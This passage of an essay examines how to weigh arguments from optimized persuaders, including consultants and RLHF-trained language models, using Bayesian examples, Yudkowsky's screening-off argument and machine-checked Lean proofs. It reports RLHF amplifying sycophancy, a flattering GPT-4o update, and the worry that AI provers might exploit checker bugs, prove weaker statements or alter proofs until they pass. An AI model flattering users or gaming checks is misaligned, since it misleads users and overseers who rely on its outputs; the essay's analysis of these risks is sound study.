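# Judging arguments made by optimized persuaders, human and AI

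## What it means to judge an argument on its merits

Judging an argument on its merits means asking whether its premises are true and how strongly they support its conclusion, regardless of who made it. Courts, scientists and philosophy teachers recommend the practice, and few people object to it when the arguer was trying to find out what is true. It becomes contested when the argument comes from an *optimized persuader*, meaning a person, organisation, process or AI system whose arguments have undergone some selection for how well they convince. Examples include lawyers, political campaigns, some traditions of thought, and language models trained on human approval.

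Suppose a town council must decide whether to replace an old road bridge. A councillor reads a two-page case for replacement: inspectors have found cracks in the main girders, the cracks have widened over five years, and repairs would cost more over two decades than a new bridge. The writer might be an engineer with no stake in the matter, a consultant paid by a construction firm to win the contract, or a language model that was rewarded in training when people found its answers convincing. If the words are the same in each case, should the councillor believe the conclusion to the same degree?

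### Assertions and arguments

Part of the case depends on trusting the writer. If the councillor has not seen the inspection reports, the statement that the cracks have widened is an *assertion* to her, and she can accept it only by relying on whoever made it. The cost comparison is closer to an *argument* because, given the figures, she can redo the sum and see whether the conclusion follows.

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes two ways of giving someone a reason to believe something. A speaker can present evidence to a hearer, who remains responsible for what he concludes from it. Or she can invite him to trust her, which Hinchman calls "telling", and so take on part of that responsibility herself. Philosophers disagree about when a hearer may accept the invitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*,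 reductionists hold that he needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, while non-reductionists hold that he may believe what he is told unless something indicates that it is false. A consultant's fee arguably gives the councillor grounds for caution on either view.

With a language model, it is unclear whether there is anyone to trust. TsviBT (2025), in the online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that people who assert something stake some reputation on it and are prepared to answer follow-up questions, and that nobody does this for model-generated text that someone merely passed on. If that is right, a councillor who gets her two pages from a model has only the argument to go on, and needs other support for each of its factual premises.

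### How far a piece of evidence should move a reader

Probability theory gives an exact way to state the councillor's problem. Her *prior* is the probability she gives the claim before seeing the new evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. By Bayes' theorem, her new odds are her prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

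Suppose a reader is 25 percent confident that a bridge needs replacing, or odds of 1 to 3, and then reads a convincing case for replacing it. If disinterested engineers would write an equally convincing case for 60 of every 100 bridges that need replacing and 10 of every 100 that do not, the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds become 6 to 3, and her confidence rises to 67 percent. If the case comes from a paid consultant who could write one as convincing for 90 of every 100 failing bridges and 60 of every 100 sound ones, the ratio is only 1.5, and her confidence rises to 33 percent. These figures are invented, but the consultant does not have to lie to produce such a gap. Most sound bridges have a few real defects, and someone who reports only those is offering filtered evidence, which is true but chosen to support one side.

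Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) give a general version of this calculation in *Argument Content and Argument Source*. They treat a report as the joint product of the facts and the source's reliability, and show that the two combine into a single likelihood ratio. Any doubt about the source lowers the ratio and limits how high it can go, so even overwhelming evidence from a partly reliable source leaves the reader some way short of certainty.

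Ordinary readers seem to reason in roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues in which, for example, one speaker says that a drug is safe because one experiment, or fifty, found no side effects, citing either the journal *Science* or a circular email. The students rated how convinced the listener ought to be. More experiments and the better source each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than their separate effects would predict. But the listener could not inspect the experiments. The students were weighing a report of evidence, which is closer to an assertion than to an argument they could check, and the study does not show what they should do after a successful check.

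One fact *screens off* another when, once the first is known, the second gives no further information about the conclusion. In symbols, A screens off B from a hypothesis H when P(H | A, B) = P(H | A). *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and, when on, makes the pavement slippery 90 percent of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 percent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 percent, whether or not they also know that it is night.

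Yudkowsky applies this to speakers. A listener, Arthur, gives 90 percent probability to a surprising statement about rocks from a famous geologist, but only 10 percent to an equally surprising one from a delinquent fourteen-year-old. He then asks each for a full technical case, with references. The cases are equally good, the references check out, and Arthur knows enough to follow every step. The geologist now has at best a minor advantage. By the same reasoning, if the councillor obtains the inspection records, has the girders measured and goes through the costs, what she learns about the bridge may make it irrelevant who wrote the two pages. TsviBT rejects the idea for written text in general, because identical texts can call for different responses if different processes produced them. Whether the councillor can ignore who wrote the pages depends largely on how complete her check was,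 since confirming that the cracks exist does not tell her what the writer left out.

### How arguments come to be optimized for persuasion

In the most familiar case, a person intentionally optimizes an argument to persuade. A consultant, for example, starts with the conclusion the client wants, looks for support, and drops the points that don't impress a test reader.

A training process can do something similar. Most widely used language models have gone through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences, often by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and train a reward model to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language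 model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. The score is a proxy for what people prefer, which is itself a proxy for what the developers wanted. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes *verifiable rewards*, where a program such as a proof checker or a software test decides whether the answer is correct, and no one's impression of the answer affects the score.

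Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when the people giving feedback lean slightly towards answers that agree with the user. (Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false.) In their idealized account, training reweights the answers that the model could already give:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

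Training makes agreement with a user's mistake more common exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average weight, e^(βr), than the correcting ones. Here r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the training favors high-reward answers. The leaning toward agreement comes from the raters' choices, and training amplifies it.

To test how often reward models favor agreement with a user's error, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user pushes a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model produce several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen reply endorsed the user's error more often on the questions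 where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. Selection for approval can therefore push answers towards the truth or away from it, depending on what the raters reward. It can also go wrong in a released product. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering. Flattery is a narrow form of persuasion, since it mostly confirms what the user already thinks, but selection works the same way for any feature that raters like, including a confident tone or a neat line of reasoning.

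Arguments can also become persuasive without a trainer or an advocate. People change an argument a little as they retell it, and they stop repeating the versions that get a poor response. After many retellings, the versions that remain are the ones listeners found worth passing on. Researchers call this process cultural selection.

RLHF selects among answers, and retelling selects among versions of an argument, whether or not anyone means to deceive. A rater who picks the more agreeable of two answers may be giving an honest opinion. The developers may want accuracy above all, and someone who passes on an old argument may sincerely believe it. So even if the councillor establishes that the person who gave her an argument is sincere, she still has reason to be suspicious of it.

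### How much a reader can check

A machine-checked proof, in which software has verified every step, is at one end of the range. The reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the accompanying prose, but little else depends on the author.

A statistical study is harder to judge on its merits. A competent reader who has the data can recompute the results and ask whether the method suits the question, but usually cannot see how carefully the researchers collected the data or how many other analyses they tried before choosing the one they published. The councillor has the same problem with the bridge. She can commission new measurements, but at some point she will have to rely on someone's instruments and judgement.

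A long verbal argument about the future, such as a forecast of how a new technology will change a society over thirty years, is the hardest kind to judge. It may have no data to recompute and no experiment to repeat, so the reader has to judge how plausible each step is, and small errors add up. If an argument has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of being right if the steps before it are, the whole chain has about a 35 percent chance of holding (0.9 to the tenth power). A reader who overrates each step by five percentage points will put that chance at about 60 percent. A persuader can therefore mislead a careful reader by making every step sound slightly more plausible than it is, without any glaring fallacy for the reader to catch.

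### Four views and what divides them

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of judging a claim true or false solely by its origin, as when someone decides that a politician's position on gun control must be wrong because she adopted it to please voters. A claim's origin can be evidence without committing this fallacy. Klement (2002) points out in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that a belief from a reliable process is probably true, while one from an unreliable process, such as asking a magic eight-ball, has only lost a reason for belief and may still be true.

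That leaves several possible answers to the councillor's question. Some writers hold that she should check the merits, and that once she has, the author hardly matters. Others would have her apply a *source discount*, letting the case move her less because a skilled persuader would have had a good-looking case either way. More cautious writers say that a reader who knows she cannot assess arguments of a certain kind should decline to be moved by them, or should practise *deference*, which means adopting a chosen authority's view in place of her own assessment. Some researchers would change the procedure by having another persuader argue for keeping the old bridge and letting the councillor judge between the two.

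The disagreement is largely factual. Relying on the merits makes sense if readers catch most of the flaws in the arguments they check. Discounting an argument because of its source makes sense if readers miss many flaws and knowing the source helps them correct for that. The right discount depends on how much accuracy arguments tend to lose when a person, a training process or a long history of retelling selects them for persuasiveness. If most persuasive arguments are also sound, readers who refuse to be persuaded will reject many sound arguments. Deferring to authorities doesn't help if readers are no better at choosing authorities than at judging arguments. Setting persuaders against each other will help only if false arguments are easier to expose than to defend when the judge knows less than either side.

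## The view that a checked argument makes its source irrelevant

People who think the councillor should check the argument's merits can accept that its author matters until she has checked them. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, uses two pairs of speakers and a causal diagram to argue that the author hardly matters afterwards.

### The two pairs of speakers

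Yudkowsky follows the case of the geologist and the delinquent with a second one, in which David and Ernie each make a surprising statement about physics. David explains his in detail, with references, while Ernie's explanation takes several leaps of faith. Both say that they have given the best explanation they could give to anyone. Arthur, the listener, assigns a probability of 90 percent to David's statement and 10 percent to Ernie's. He then asks about their credentials and finds them much the same. Whether both are physicists or both are clowns, Arthur still considers David's statement more likely to be true.

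The geologist's lead over the delinquent nearly disappeared when their arguments were equally good, but David keeps his lead when the credentials are equal. Yudkowsky concludes that argument and authority are not symmetrical. People who know only a speaker's authority still want to hear the argument, but once they have the whole argument, the authority tells them very little more.

The explanation is causal. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who meet those arguments change their minds:

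truth → argument → expert belief

An expert's belief is evidence because Arthur can reason backwards along this chain, from the belief to the existence of some good argument, and from there to the truth. When he has the argument itself, he already holds the middle link, and the belief at the far end adds nothing:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

A companion essay, *Hug the Query* (Yudkowsky, 2007), turns this into advice to look for evidence as close to the question as possible. When the Wright brothers say that their plane will fly, a listener who compares reputations will side with Lord Kelvin, the eminent physicist, against two bicycle mechanics. A listener who can follow the brothers' calculations has much less need for reputations, and one who watches the plane fly mostly doesn't need the calculations either. Yudkowsky counts the speaker's rationality and rank as distant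 evidence, since neither can make a plane fly. He accepts that people must often judge the speaker because they lack the background or the time, or because the information is private, but he thinks they should feel that something is missing when they do.

### Whether the diagram proves the asymmetry

One commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* liked its conclusion but found nothing in the essay to support it. The commenter wrote that rearranging a few words would produce an equally plausible argument that authority screens off evidence. The essay's equation follows from its diagram, but Yudkowsky put argument in the middle of the diagram because he already believed that arguments are what persuade experts.

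Two replies give a decent justification for the direction of the arrows. When another reader asked under *Hug the Query* where the causal structure came from, Yudkowsky replied that giving a theory's supporters more authority would not make the theory true or its arguments stronger. A commenter on the earlier essay made a similar point, that evidence often changes what experts believe but never the other way around.

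The equation also depends on there being no other arrows in the diagram, and that assumption is less secure. An expert may know things that are not in the argument, which opens a second path from the truth to the expert's belief. Yudkowsky also places the speaker at the end of the chain, as someone the argument has already convinced. An optimized persuader belongs at the beginning, because the persuader's aims help determine which argument the listener hears. Arrows then lead to the argument from both the truth and the persuader.

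Yudkowsky's own essay uses a pair of dice to explain what happens when two arrows meet in a causal diagram. Knowing the first roll doesn't help predict the second until someone announces that the total is 7. After that, a 6 on the first die means a 1 on the second. Similarly, before the councillor reads anything, she can't learn about the girders from the news that a construction firm has hired a consultant. Once she has read an impressive report, the same news becomes informative, because the consultant's skill is a rival explanation of why the report is impressive.

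The source stops mattering when a checked argument guarantees its conclusion. If the premises are certainly true and the conclusion follows from them, its probability is 1, and no fact about the writer can change that. A commenter on *Hug the Query* asked whether Kelvin's opinion stops mattering because the flight screens it off, or only because the flight brings the probability so close to 100 percent. For a persuader's argument, the second explanation is safer, and it implies that the source loses relevance as the check approaches certainty.

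### The premises of the view

The view therefore holds only if the judge has the whole argument, can assess every step, and knows of no evidence that it leaves out.

Yudkowsky builds the first condition into the story by having David and Ernie swear that they have held nothing back. A commenter named Robin objected that few fields produce full technical cases for audiences able to follow them, and that people often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. Another commenter pointed out that an experienced mathematician may be confident of a result long before they can sketch a proof, and that nobody could retrace those intuitions without years of the same mathematics. Yudkowsky agreed with Robin and fell back on the rule of thumb that people should rely more on the arguments wherever they can, because they tend to give authority too much credit when they can partly evaluate the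 arguments.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because readers who lack the ability may not realize they lack it. One commenter describes a mathematically inclined school student who checks every line of a proof and finds no problem. A mathematician glances at the proof and says it is invalid. The student has the whole argument and has checked it, but would be unwise to ignore the mathematician.

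A calculation with invented figures shows how much the source still matters to such a student. Suppose the student passes every valid proof but also half of the invalid ones, and that 90 percent of professionals' proofs are valid, against 20 percent of amateurs'. After the student has found no flaw, a professional's proof has a 95 percent chance of being valid and an amateur's has a 33 percent chance. If the same proofs went instead to a checker that passes only one invalid proof in 10,000, both chances would rise above 99.9 percent, and the source would hardly matter. The student knows only that they found no flaw, which is weaker than knowing that there is none. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl goes further and argues that a person may sometimes stay unmoved by an argument even when they can find no flaw in it.

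Even professionals are sometimes in the student's position. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says that he gave up on fully understanding some of the field's central results, including the original proof of the PCP theorem, after hearing the authors give talks on them. He writes that in such cases one has to trust the authors and whoever else has read the paper.

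Yudkowsky concedes that a good authority is more likely to know about any counterevidence, and that a listener cannot make up for a lesser authority's ignorance by studying the evidence that authority did consider. Judging how strong a step in an argument is may also take intuitions that come only with decades of practice. He would therefore give a statement about probability more credence if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if it came from himself, but only slightly more, because he has caught an error in one of Jaynes's books by doing the algebra. In the comments, he says readers should not follow the essay's advice at all on global warming, because so many observations bear on it that a person who tries to weigh them alone will do worse than one who tries to pick the right authority.

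The concession covers arguers who omit things more or less by accident, out of honest ignorance, but a clever arguer hired to defend one side omits things on purpose. In both cases, if readers first learned about the subject from the argument, their not knowing of anything missing is weak evidence that nothing is.

### Proofs that software has checked

All of these conditions nearly hold in one field, mathematical proof. People and AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a programming language. A small program at Lean's core, the *kernel*, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps.

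In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, which had stood since 1999, and both companies published Lean proofs. The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. Given n on-off switches and a list of conditions, each involving three of them, one must find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2^n attempts. ETH, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) states it, says that there is some constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

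2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

As n grows, log log n / √log n approaches zero. The exponent therefore eventually falls below cn, however small c is, so the hypothesis is false.

All three premises are much more plausible for a Lean proof than for the bridge. A Lean file has to contain the whole argument, because the check fails if a step is missing. The kernel checks every step, so readers don't have to rely on their own competence, which they might overrate. Omitted evidence cannot weaken a valid deduction, whereas someone who has heard only about the cracks in a bridge may change their mind on learning that the girders carry no load.

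The prover's motives become irrelevant for the same reason. A model that had learned only to please its raters, or even to deceive them, could get a false theorem past the kernel only by finding an invalid step that the kernel accepts. A confident tone and elegant prose would not help, since the kernel processes neither. A proof that passes is therefore almost as trustworthy from a hostile prover as from a friendly one.

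OpenAI's other results are consistent with this. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, describes the 722 papers that OpenAI released that month, only some of which came with Lean code. Three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

### What people must still check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the theorem in the file, but not that this theorem is the one in the headline. Anthropic acknowledges this in its notes to its ETH proof, quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026): "No machine checks that this file says what the paper says."

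Xena uses two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily a statement can go wrong. They state that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This slip is harmless because Lean would not accept a proof of a false statement. The dangerous mistake is to state something true but weaker than the advertised result. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with accompanying Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. One of those papers proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" would have wrongly concluded that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

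The author's incentives matter again here because training that rewards a model for accepted proofs could push it towards easier statements, and the kernel would accept those proofs too. Somebody has to read the statement, and several people did for ETH. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Stefan Szeider of TU Wien found that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result. The running time it gives is somewhat slower than the paper's but still refutes the hypothesis. According to Novaknown, a volunteer named Totó Busnello read both companies' formal statements by hand. Another, Carlos Toledo, noticed that the Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine while the papers referred to an ordinary computer, and later reported checks that connect the two. Toledo adds that whether Lean's definition of ETH matches the textbook's "remains a reading, not a theorem".

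How much reading this takes varies widely. Anthropic kept its statement file short so that a person could check it. The Xena blog describes a much larger case, a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones. Checking those definitions is still far less work for a person than checking the proof.

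People must also make sure that the checker is sound. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding software bugs in 2026 and found a short series of them in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some users worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of producing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen one do so unless asked. The standard precaution is to run a proof through several independently written checkers, in the hope that they do not share a bug. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

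The AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, from November 2026, was checked this way within hours. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 of the proof's modules compiled, that its main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that con-leche and another independent checker accepted the full proof. Con-leche also confirmed that the five theorems matched a separately published statement of what the proof was supposed to show. A reader who accepts all this is trusting the people who wrote and ran the checkers rather than the prover.

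Checking a formal proof does not show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until it passes. They maintain that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up, and that the Lean proof does not match the written one. If the formal statement is right, the mismatch is harmless to a reader who wants to know only whether the theorem is true, but it matters to a reader who wants to learn why the theorem is true or to reuse the method. Such readers do better with a simpler argument. For the refutation of ETH, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted shorter proofs within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes a simpler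 one that appeared a month later.

The kernel also doesn't check what people infer from a theorem. Szeider calculated that on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes anything that could fit in any computer's memory, OpenAI's algorithm just tries all the possibilities. Fortnow notes that it brings no improvement for other well-known hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. Someone who argued that computer security will soon collapse because ETH has been refuted would be adding an ordinary verbal argument to a theorem, and Lean's guarantees don't cover that argument. Most of what AI systems write, including research on their own safety, is also ordinary verbal argument.

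### The charge that attention to sources is an all-purpose excuse

Supporters of the merits view also object on practical grounds that a reader who may discount arguments for their origins can always find a reason to discount the unwelcome ones, since everyone has some motive, training or background that might have distorted their judgement. Yudkowsky calls such charges "fully generic accusations" in *Hug the Query* and warns that learning about more biases can make a person reason worse by giving them more accusations to use. Even a correct accusation does not settle whether the claim is true, because a person with biased reasons for saying that the sun is shining may still be right.

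Dismissing an argument because of its source is especially hard on people with little standing. The Wright brothers had no authority to match Kelvin's, so only their calculations could have earned them a hearing. If listeners judge only the source, outsiders who are right have no way to show it, and established experts who are wrong never have to answer them. Checking the merits holds outsiders and experts to the same test, which is fairer to the speaker and helps a community find its mistakes sooner.

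The reply is that a reader can apply a source discount evenly. Before opening any report, the councillor might decide to let a commissioned report multiply or divide her odds by no more than 1.5, whichever side commissioned it. The construction firm's report would then raise her odds from 1:3 to 1.5:3, and an equally good report from a group that wants to keep the old bridge would return them to 1:3. Because she set the rule in advance, she could not use it to throw out the report she disliked. The rule need not penalise low standing either. It discounts a report because its arguments were selected for persuasiveness, and a famous firm with a communications department may have done much more of that selection than two bicycle mechanics.

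An even discount treats a report full of decisive measurements like one full of rhetoric. The councillor can avoid much of this problem by discounting only what she has to take on trust and giving full weight to whatever she has verified. The two camps then disagree less than they seem to, because the discount shrinks as the check improves and is almost nothing for a theorem whose statement she has read and whose proof several checkers have accepted.

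She still has to decide who counts as an optimized persuader, and her preferences can influence that decision. A commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* observed that people appeal to authority or to argument depending on which favours them. A reader can abuse the merits view in the same way, by examining an unwelcome argument until some weakness turns up, accepting a welcome one after a single reading, and describing both as checking the merits.

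## The view that a persuader's argument should be discounted

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) makes the best-known case for discounting an argument because of its source, though Yudkowsky also made the case against doing so. The essay describes two sealed boxes, A and B, exactly one of which holds a diamond. Outward signs give some indication of which one. For instance, a blue stamp is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. A clever arguer offers to speak for whichever owner pays more, and B's owner wins the bidding. The arguer writes at the bottom of a page that the diamond is in box B, then fills the space above with signs that point to B and leaves out every sign that points to A.

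A curious inquirer instead lists the signs on both boxes, weighs them, and only then writes down how likely it is that the diamond is in B. Her figure depends on the signs, so it is evidence about where the diamond is. The arguer would have written whichever conclusion won the auction, whatever the signs were, so his conclusion is mainly evidence about which owner paid more.

The arguer's premises are harder to deal with than his conclusion. A buyer who can examine the boxes can add up the signs for herself, much as the merits view recommends. But suppose she can't look, and the law forbids the arguer to lie but doesn't require him to tell her everything. Each sign he mentions is real and does favour B. If she gave each one full weight, an arguer with enough signs to choose from could make her believe anything.

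### Why the same true statement can deserve different weights

Yudkowsky answers that the buyer should update on both the blue stamp and the fact that this arguer, given how he chooses what to say, mentioned it. He illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each head that a listener sees for herself doubles the odds that the coin favours heads. But after this report, the probability she should give to the coin favouring heads could be almost anything, depending on why the speaker mentioned those flips.

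If the speaker picked the three flips before tossing the coin, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads, so the listener should be 89 percent confident that it does. If the speaker always names every head, the other seven flips were tails, and her confidence should fall to about 6 percent. A speaker who wants her to believe the coin favours heads might name three heads whenever there are at least three. She learns only that there were at least three, which happens 99.7 percent of the time with a coin that favours heads and 70 percent with one that favours tails, so she should be about 59 percent confident.

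The consultant who lists a bridge's few real defects is usually in the same position as that last speaker, so the councillor learns little from his list even if she has confirmed every item on it.

### How much a persuader's success is worth

A hired arguer's case can be worth something, although the story of the two boxes, taken literally, suggests otherwise. It is often difficult to make a convincing case for something false, and the arguer may run out of material. If a prosecutor produces ten witnesses and a recording, and they hold up, it hardly matters that his job is to win convictions. Even if the arguer's choice of conclusion carries no information, his success in supporting it is some evidence that it is true, provided that he would have found it harder to support if it were false.

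A small model shows how much. Suppose a judge reads an argument and either finds it sound or does not. A draft looks sound to her with probability 0.5 if its conclusion is true and 0.1 if its conclusion is false. She starts at 50 percent. The persuader writes n independent drafts and shows her the best, so she sees a sound-looking argument whenever at least one draft looks sound. The chance of that is

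1 − (1 − 0.5)^n if the conclusion is true

1 − (1 − 0.1)^n if the conclusion is false

Suppose a reader starts out 50 percent confident that a persuader is right, and each draft he writes has an independent 50 percent chance of looking sound if he is right and a 10 percent chance if he is wrong. If he writes one draft and it looks sound, reading it raises her confidence to 83 percent. If he writes ten and shows her one that looks sound, her confidence rises only to 60.5 percent, even if the argument is word for word the same, because he had a 99.9 percent chance of producing one if he is right and a 65 percent chance if he is wrong. With fifty drafts, he would almost certainly have a sound-looking argument either way, so her confidence rises only to 50.1 percent.

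The result is very different if she is a better judge. Suppose that when a conclusion is false, she mistakes only one draft in a thousand for a sound argument. A persuader who is wrong and writes ten drafts then has a 1 percent chance of producing one she accepts, and an argument that looks sound to her raises her confidence in its conclusion to 99 percent.

| Independent drafts | Belief if 1 in 10 drafts for a false conclusion looks sound | Belief if 1 in 1,000 does |
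|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 60.5% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 50.1% | 95.3% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 61.3% |

A thousand drafts mislead the careful judge about as much as ten mislead the careless one. When there are many drafts, the right discount depends roughly on the number of drafts multiplied by the judge's error rate. The councillor therefore can't set the discount just from knowing that a lobbyist wrote the report, or just from reading it closely and finding no mistake. She also has to consider how many drafts the lobbyist tried and how often she misses mistakes. The model also explains why a Lean proof needs almost no discount even when an AI system made thousands of attempts at it, since the kernel's error rate is close to zero.

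The calculation assumes that the drafts are independent, which they seldom are, so the right discount can be smaller or larger than the table shows. If ten drafts all reword one idea, they will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case they count as a single draft, and her belief stays at 83 percent. But a persuader who learns from each failure can aim the next draft at something the judge tends to miss, and then ten drafts may be as effective as fifty independent ones.

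AI developers often run a search of this kind deliberately, by having a model produce answers until one passes an automatic check. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this practice on programming problems with models of that period. On one benchmark, they collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model, kept those that passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, and ran them against a much more thorough hidden set. Weaker models had a higher share of programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Some of those models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

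When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard for the model, so a program that finally passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests.

### When a persuader's search helps the judge

Writing more drafts also gives the persuader more chances to make a true conclusion look sound, which the table leaves out. Suppose the careless judge accepts the conclusion whenever the argument looks sound and rejects it otherwise. She is right 70 percent of the time if the persuader writes one draft, 80 percent if he writes three, 67 percent if he writes ten, and about 50 percent if he writes fifty. So a moderate amount of searching can leave her better informed overall, even though an argument that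 looks sound is then weaker evidence for its conclusion.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion about numerical evidence. It compares a researcher who reports a random measurement with one who takes many measurements and reports the highest. A judge who knows how many measurements the researcher took does better with the highest one than with a random one if the errors follow a bell curve, but worse if they follow an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail.

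When errors follow a bell curve, the highest of many varies less than a single error does, so someone judging the argument can subtract the expected exaggeration and get a more precise figure than an unselected one. When the errors have a long upper tail, the highest varies more, and the same subtraction leaves a less precise figure. Selection by an interested party is therefore not always harmful, but the benefit usually depends on making the right correction.

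### What silence reveals

A judge can also learn from what a persuader leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them, and the seller cannot lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said that there were at least three. If he says "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". A seller who knows that buyers will reason this way does best to state the exact number.

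Economists call this process unravelling. When several kinds of seller stay silent, buyers treat them all as average, so the best of them gains by speaking up. That lowers the average of the sellers who are still silent, and the best of those then gains by speaking up too. This continues until only the worst is left, with nothing to gain by speaking up.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) proves a general version for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal but not misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything he withholds is as unfavourable as it could be, so he discloses everything that matters to her decision. If real persuaders behaved like this, filtered evidence would not be a problem, because their audience's scepticism would be enough to make them disclose the missing facts.

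Persuaders often don't disclose everything, because the result that they will depends on the buyer knowing when the salesman is holding something back. A buyer knows that a box contains some number of apples, but a councillor may not know that a second inspection took place. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) mentions other obstacles that earlier researchers had found, including the cost of disclosing and listeners too naive to infer bad news from silence. Some people would also lose by full disclosure however good their news is. If a shopper proved to a monopolist exactly what a product was worth to her, the monopolist would charge her that price.

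Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few items. The salesman shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes the rest are no better than the worst he has shown. This version is closer to reading a short report. If a consultant examined the whole bridge but had space to report only five defects, the councillor should assume that any omitted defects are no more serious than the mildest of the five.

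Discounting a persuader's argument can be correct on average and still be unfair to an honest speaker. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) studies speakers who want a listener to think well of something and who hold different amounts of data about it. A speaker with a large dataset can drop unfavourable observations until the rest looks like an honest sample from a better situation. Speakers who have little data, or whose news really is good, disclose all of it and are still doubted because others hide data. These speakers do worse than they would if everyone saw all the data, while speakers with large datasets do better.

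### A judge who makes no mistakes and still loses

Disclosure models let the persuader choose what to report. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) instead lets him choose what to investigate. Its example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows all this. She wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, considers both kinds of error equally bad, and initially puts the probability of guilt at 30 percent.

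Out of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits all of them because each is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, she convicts 30. The prosecutor can get more convictions by designing an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in every seven innocent ones.

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
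| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

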